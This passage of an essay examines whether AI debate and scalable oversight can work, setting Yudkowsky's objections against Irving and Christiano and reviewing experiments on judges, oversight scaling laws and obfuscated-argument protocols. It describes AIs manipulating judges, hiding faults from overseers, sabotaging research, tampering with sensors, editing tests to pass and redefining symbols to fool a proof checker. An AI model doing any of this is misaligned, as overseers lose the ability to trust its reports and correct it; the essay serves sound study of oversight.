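The prime-counting debate from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose most judges think 91 is prime, and Alice adds one to the true count. Bob traces her error down to 91. The judge sides with Alice unless Bob points out that 7 × 13 = 91, which the judge can check. So a shared error makes the debate fail only if no further argument would correct it. Yudkowsky accepts that asking a question in several ways can sometimes get around a bias, but denies that there is always a way to do so.

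### What judges would need instead

Commenters on the essay answered the coin-flip question by saying that judgments need to carry some information about the truth. This distinguishes people from coins without requiring people to be unbiased. But the calculation suggests that it isn't enough. In the mixed case, each judge is right 58 percent of the time, which is better than a coin, and a clever debater still wins. The judgments have to carry information about the particular questions where the debate ends up.

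Another commenter pointed to the surprisingly popular algorithm, which can recover the truth when the majority is wrong. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that most people get this wrong. If 65 percent say Philadelphia but the average prediction was 75 percent, the method rejects Philadelphia. This is a counterexample to the idea that judges must be unbiased. But the method needs an informed minority, and there may not be one on a question about aligning a superintelligence.

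Irving had worked on the problem before the ILIAD discussion, in his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post starts from a computation M that consults a human H at many points. M is too large to run in full, and debate is a shortcut to its result. The basic requirement is that M(H), the full computation with that human, would give a safe answer. Repeating a question can correct for H's random mistakes but not for mistakes H makes every time, so M has to be designed to tolerate those. Irving assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions and looks for debate rules that work despite those errors.

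A possible answer to Yudkowsky is therefore that debate can tolerate biased judges if their biases are rare and the reasoning built on their judgments has enough redundancy. This doesn't establish that real human errors are rare enough, or that they don't affect the questions that matter most.

Irving doesn't claim otherwise. In another forum comment he separated two requirements: the full computation has to be safe, and training has to produce an AI that behaves as the computation would. Systematic human bias can make the computation unsafe before training begins. He called this "a big issue" and gave an example that involves the kind of question Yudkowsky has in mind: organisations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, but "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

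Other readers rejected the comparison with physics. One thought that getting good decisions from imperfect judges was more like building a bridge out of things that aren't bridges, with many separate difficulties and many partial solutions. No known law conserves human error the way physical law conserves momentum. Yudkowsky admits in the essay that people can demand too simple an answer, for example by rejecting evolution because nobody can name the monkey that gave birth to a non-monkey. His physics analogy is a good reason to ask debate's supporters for their key idea, but it can't show that they won't find one.

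### The essay contest

Yudkowsky also cites a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, offered $50,000 prizes for essays that disputed its views on AI. Those views included a median estimate of 2050 for human-level AI and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. By his account, every prize went to an essay arguing for later dates or lower risks. He had already published an essay explaining why 2050 was too late, for reasons he describes as about 100 percent correct in hindsight. He concludes that the community had access to the right argument but couldn't recognise it.

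Commenters objected that 2050 was a median with wide error bars. The 2020 report behind it gave a range from 2025 to 2100, with 2040 as the most likely date. A median of 2050 means a 50 percent chance of an earlier date, so early arrival is some evidence against the estimate but doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake.

Another commenter found a passage in Yudkowsky's earlier essay where he suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, which turned out to be wrong. His conclusion therefore held up better than one of his reasons, and it is unclear what a perfect judge in 2022 should have made of the essay. The contest also had no opponents answering each other point by point, as a debate would. It is a fair warning that a panel of thoughtful people can all lean the same way, but a weak test of debate.

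Yudkowsky claims more broadly that scholars have always been bad at telling who is right until an experiment settles the matter. One reader replied that mathematics succeeds while relying mostly on argument. Mathematicians can break a proof into steps that any trained person can check, and now often do so by computer. Much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Irving is about whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence can be broken up in the same way.

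### Whether every plan needs good judges

One commenter, also sceptical of debate, thought that bad judges were a problem for every approach, not just debate. If humans did all the alignment research themselves, they would still disagree, and someone would have to decide who was right. Any approach would fail if that person had average judgment. The commenter hoped that someone who could work out a sound alignment plan by reading, thinking and talking to colleagues could also judge a debate between AIs about one.

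Yudkowsky argued that an AI smart enough to solve alignment is also smart enough to fool him about whether it has. He expected to be a much better judge than anyone the AI companies would choose, but he didn't propose himself for the job. Another reader doubted his argument because an AI might become able to solve alignment before it could reliably deceive a careful expert, but thought it would be crazy for a plan to rely on this.

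The commenter is right that every plan needs good judgment from someone. But the AI debaters, unlike human researchers arguing with one another, would be superhuman persuaders trained on the judge's verdicts. A person who could judge the researchers' arguments well could still be misled by the AIs.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who start with false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote one true and one false statement about each of ten aspects of every subject. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general subject. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between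 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI that argued for one side, a set-up known as consultancy.

The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after for selected results.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
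| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Reading debates produced statistically significant gains in accuracy, while consultancy produced no gain. This is good evidence that an opponent helps people correct a mistaken belief. However, a single human judge who had read a debate chose the correct statement of two only 57.6 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. On questions about a different aspect of the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which could easily be chance.

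Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges, because judges with different biases may not all make the same mistake. Voting helped human judges but did not significantly help AI judges. When similar judges deliberated, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Diverse panels may therefore make fewer shared errors, but they can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes.

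The debaters in this study were much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky worries about. The study used Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model that several newer ones have surpassed, and the researchers prompted it to argue but did not train it to win. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed. A superhuman debater would have trained against human verdicts and learned which beliefs to exploit. The results therefore support debate as a way to correct ordinary misconceptions, but they barely weaken the objection in item 36.

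Experiments that train the debaters come a little closer to Yudkowsky's concern. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's flaws. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2026, found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. These results are compatible, because an opponent can make a judge harder to fool without making the judge safe from exploitation. Neither experiment had a debater far beyond human ability.

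### Where debate's supporters would use it

UK AISI's 2025 safety case for debate makes a narrower claim than the one Yudkowsky attacks. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument requires that the agent has become good at the debate game and that success at the game means the agent is mostly honest. It also requires that training continues during use, that the agent stays honest throughout, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

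"Mostly honest" is good enough only in a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake is a disaster and developers can correct the agent as they go. Even there, the argument assumes good human input, so it takes for granted some of what Yudkowsky disputes. Continued training would not correct a blind spot shared by the people making the corrections.

Whether alignment research counts as low-stakes depends on how its results are used. A company can repeat a doubtful experiment. But if judges wrongly approve a method for aligning a superintelligence and the company uses it, the mistake takes effect on the first critical try, when it is too late to retrain the system.

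## Whether a weaker overseer can check stronger reasoning

Yudkowsky thinks people can't work out what a superintelligence's plan would do, so he wouldn't trust the judge of a debate to approve such a plan, even if the judge were unbiased and no debater could manipulate them.

### Why people might be unable to check a plan

Yudkowsky makes this case in items 28 to 31 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. His usual example is nanotechnology. Suppose an AI gives reviewers a list of DNA sequences, which a laboratory will turn into proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The reviewers can't survey the designs the AI considered, because it searched among options that would never occur to them. They also can't work out the effects of the design it chose, because those depend on how the proteins behave in a world that people only partly understand. Watching the AI isn't a reliable check either, because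 an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, even about how clever it is.

In item 30, Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use once humans have checked it. He argues that a pivotal act has to rely on something the AI has worked out and people haven't, because otherwise people could already do it. If people could trace every effect of the AI's plan in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

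In an online discussion in September 2021, a researcher suggested that people could check an AI's explanation of a design without having to produce either themselves. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could argue convincingly for something false and might also manipulate the reader through the text, so people would need a reason to trust the AI before they read its explanation.

Item 30 sets a stricter standard for checking than engineers usually do. Engineers can confirm that a bridge will carry its load without predicting everything it will do to the town. But Yudkowsky assumes that the designer hid a fault on purpose, which engineers rarely have to do. He adds that nobody could fully vouch for a plan from an unaligned human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them.

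### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than generating it in virtually every domain.

But much of that experience comes from trying things out. A drug trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands why. Developers can't run that kind of trial on an AI that would kill everyone if it failed, so the general rule helps only if they can check the work by reading it or by testing it on weaker systems.

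Christiano expects them to have many chances to do that. He thinks early powerful AIs will learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which will involve many humans at first. Such AIs could speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and no single act of theirs would have to be pivotal.

He also answers the worries about collusion and manipulation. He argues that developers don't have to rely on the AIs' incentives, because training can keep searching until it finds a model that raises compelling objections to another model's proposals. He expects early AIs to be too messy to reason about one another's code. He also sees no reason why AIs should become superhuman at persuasion before research, since developers will train and equip them mainly for research. He holds part of this view only "very weakly".

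Christiano concedes in a footnote that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that humans couldn't recognise the tampering, even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. Some bad actions might also have no visible consequences for years. Checking a solution may be easier than generating one for most problems, but an AI trying to deceive its overseers would look for the exceptions.

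### Whether success with weaker systems carries over

Yudkowsky argues in item 10 that developers can't teach an AI to be safe by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns still holds in dangerous ones. He adds in item 12 that greater intelligence opens up new options and new ways of thinking, so a problem that developers fixed in a weak system may return in a strong one.

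In item 13, Yudkowsky considers an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started deceiving people in this way. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems. If they fail, he says, the later problems hardly matter because everyone dies anyway.

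Yudkowsky doesn't deny that researchers can deliberately produce some problems early. He thinks doing so helps only if they predict all the really dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work later.

He applied similar reasoning in March 2021, when he commented on a draft research proposal by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. One of Cotra's ideas, known as sandwiching, was to have less expert people train a model on a task and then have experts judge whether the training had worked. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good health advice out of a language model, and doctors would grade the results. The researchers would learn whether their method lets people supervise a model that knows more than they do.

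Yudkowsky thought this was potentially interesting, but he warned that a method might work in the experiment only because certain conditions held there:

- The AI wasn't capable enough to model human psychology in detail.
- The training applied only a small amount of optimization, so it didn't search very hard for answers that would score well.
- The AI faced the same kind of environment in testing as in training, whereas a very capable AI would change its environment by acting in it.

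He wanted researchers to list five such conditions before anyone announced they had solved alignment. His comments were friendlier than Cotra expected, and he said he would look for other funding, possibly MIRI's own, if Open Philanthropy did not fund good work in this area.

### Keeping the overseer close behind

Christiano hopes to avoid large jumps in capability. In a 2017 exchange on Facebook, he accepted that an arbitrarily powerful black box would kill the people who dealt with it. But he wrote that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. He wanted alignment to be an "inductive invariant", a property that each system passes on to the next. Then nobody would have to align an extremely powerful system all at once, and overseers helped by the latest aligned AI would never be far behind the system in training.

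Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would say an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but developers are unlikely to get one. On his account of Yudkowsky's view, even the first, unintelligent assistant has to come from a learning process, and a process powerful enough to produce it could also produce an agent with dangerous goals inside the model. Training a long series of imitators would also be slow, so somebody else would build the stronger system directly.

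Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI like those that already existed, so anyone who held this view should be able to say what would go wrong with those systems. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would say they couldn't help much, and that the danger would come once AI had the memory and planning they lacked. Today's models have a good deal of both and can divide long tasks among copies of themselves, as the agent teams described earlier did, yet people can still study and retrain them. The first step therefore doesn't seem to require a system that kills its developers, but this is little evidence about the later steps.

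In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly discussed whether AI would improve gradually or in sharp jumps. Both already thought alignment was hard, but the question matters for oversight because a sharp jump would leave the overseer far behind. In 2022 Christiano wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because training can continue as intelligence rises. Yet he also thought the world might go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, or even months. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that developers may struggle to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than humans.

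Small steps also have to be very reliable. If each step has an independent 99 percent chance of preserving alignment, a hundred steps have about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of preserving it.

Engels and colleagues studied the effect of the gap in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, and fitted curves to the results. They measured general ability on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent. They then modelled chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. For a gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

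| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight success rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best by a wide margin, but its success rate was only slightly better than a coin flip, too low to guarantee safety. These estimates come from simple games, and the odds would be better if the overseer were closer in capability to the system, so they don't rule out Christiano's plan. But they make it hard to assume that oversight will keep up by itself.

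### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the debaters are equally strong. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob wins because he can count the primes in each half of the range and point to the false total. Now suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes of different sizes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. Alice splits her claim into two parts:

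1. The number has no factor from 2 up to some number X.
2. It has no factor between X and its square root.

One part must be false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he may dispute a true part, and even if he guesses right, Alice splits that part again.

If the judge rejected any argument that Bob says contains a flaw he can't locate, a dishonest Bob could defeat every long, correct argument by claiming that it has such a flaw. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the judge will miss the false step 98 percent of the time.

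In this example, Bob might persuade the judge by explaining the quick test, but in other cases he has less to show the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. People in those experiments debated physics problems, and it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for every problem the researchers had studied. Amplification has the same weakness. If a person splits a question into parts the assistant can't answer, nobody can be sure of spotting the bad answer without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

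### Debating with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that part next. With the 600-digit number, Bob can give each part 50 percent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably say which estimate is too low, and Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

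They prove that Bob can do this, on average, without much more computing than Alice uses. But he can also defeat a delicate but correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. If she can't find one, the judge will reject her claim even when it is true. The guarantee against false claims is also only an average over many questions, so it gives little assurance about any single one, such as a question that decides whether to run a superintelligence.

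The first version of the proof had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Experts had missed this flaw in an argument about how to find flaws, but three other researchers found and fixed it and are now co-authors. However, nobody had been trying to hide the error.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a part at random, using carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that part.

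Their main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Other arguments can hide a lie much more easily:

| Alice's argument | Fewest lies that could change the result | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
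|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 17/66, about 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1/50, or 2% |
| All 99 steps of a chain are true | 1 | 1/99, about 1% |

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, the "fractional block sensitivity". Every part gets a weight, and any set of lies large enough to change the result must weigh at least 1 in total. The smallest total weight that all the parts can have under this rule is ρ. Bob picks each part in proportion to its weight, so he picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. In the first row, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 3.9.

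Each part can split into further parts. If this happens d times, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 300 repeated debates would catch it 99 percent of the time. The judge looks at one piece of the argument per debate, which is far less work than checking the full argument. If every claim had 99 parts, the full argument would have 970,299 pieces at the bottom. The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth, and ten levels would take nearly five million.

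Bob doesn't need to know which parts are false, only how the argument fits together. The proof assumes that the human judge answers the last small question correctly, so it doesn't cover errors that judges share. Alice must also be able to find an argument with a low ρ and answer all its parts.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without examining how they reach them. Complexity theory has stronger methods that do look inside the box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these would work on people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment.

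Debate can greatly reduce the work of checking a huge argument if many independent pieces of evidence support the conclusion, but it helps very little if the case for a plan is a long chain of steps and one false step defeats the whole case. Yudkowsky expects the first AI capable of killing everyone to break many safety assumptions at once, so the case for running it looks more like a chain.

### Proofs and research work

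A mathematical proof also fails if a single step is false, but people can still check a proof written in a formal language by having a computer test every step. Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. It is far simpler than an AI that can write such proofs, and it can certify mathematics that most readers couldn't follow.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a weaker checker can never verify stronger reasoning. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The DeepMind agents described earlier got false solutions past a checker by redefining the symbols. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will not harm us" as a statement that Lean could check.

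Ordinary research has no such checker. Li and colleagues describe an AI doing social science that calculates hundreds of statistics about different groups and reports only the most surprising one. The conclusion could be worthless even if every number in the paper were correct, and a judge would have to know what the AI left out to see that.

Software falls somewhere in between, because automated tests can catch many faults in code but not all. Li and colleagues point out that when developers set up a training environment slightly wrong, AIs often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so they always pass. In some cases, models that learned to cheat this way also became dishonest and harmful in settings unrelated to coding.

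Researchers caught and could study those cases, which is the kind of early lesson Christiano hopes for. But an edited test is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, while a misleading choice of statistics or a weak argument that a new safety method works may be hard to recognise even then.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment work is much harder to check than a proof in Lean. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", so adding researchers or money would mostly produce noise. If he is right, AIs doing alignment research would also mostly produce noise, and would produce it faster.

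Christiano thinks it is closer to ordinary research and development, where people can test ideas on toy models and spot problems in proposals they couldn't have written. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, with little help from experiments.
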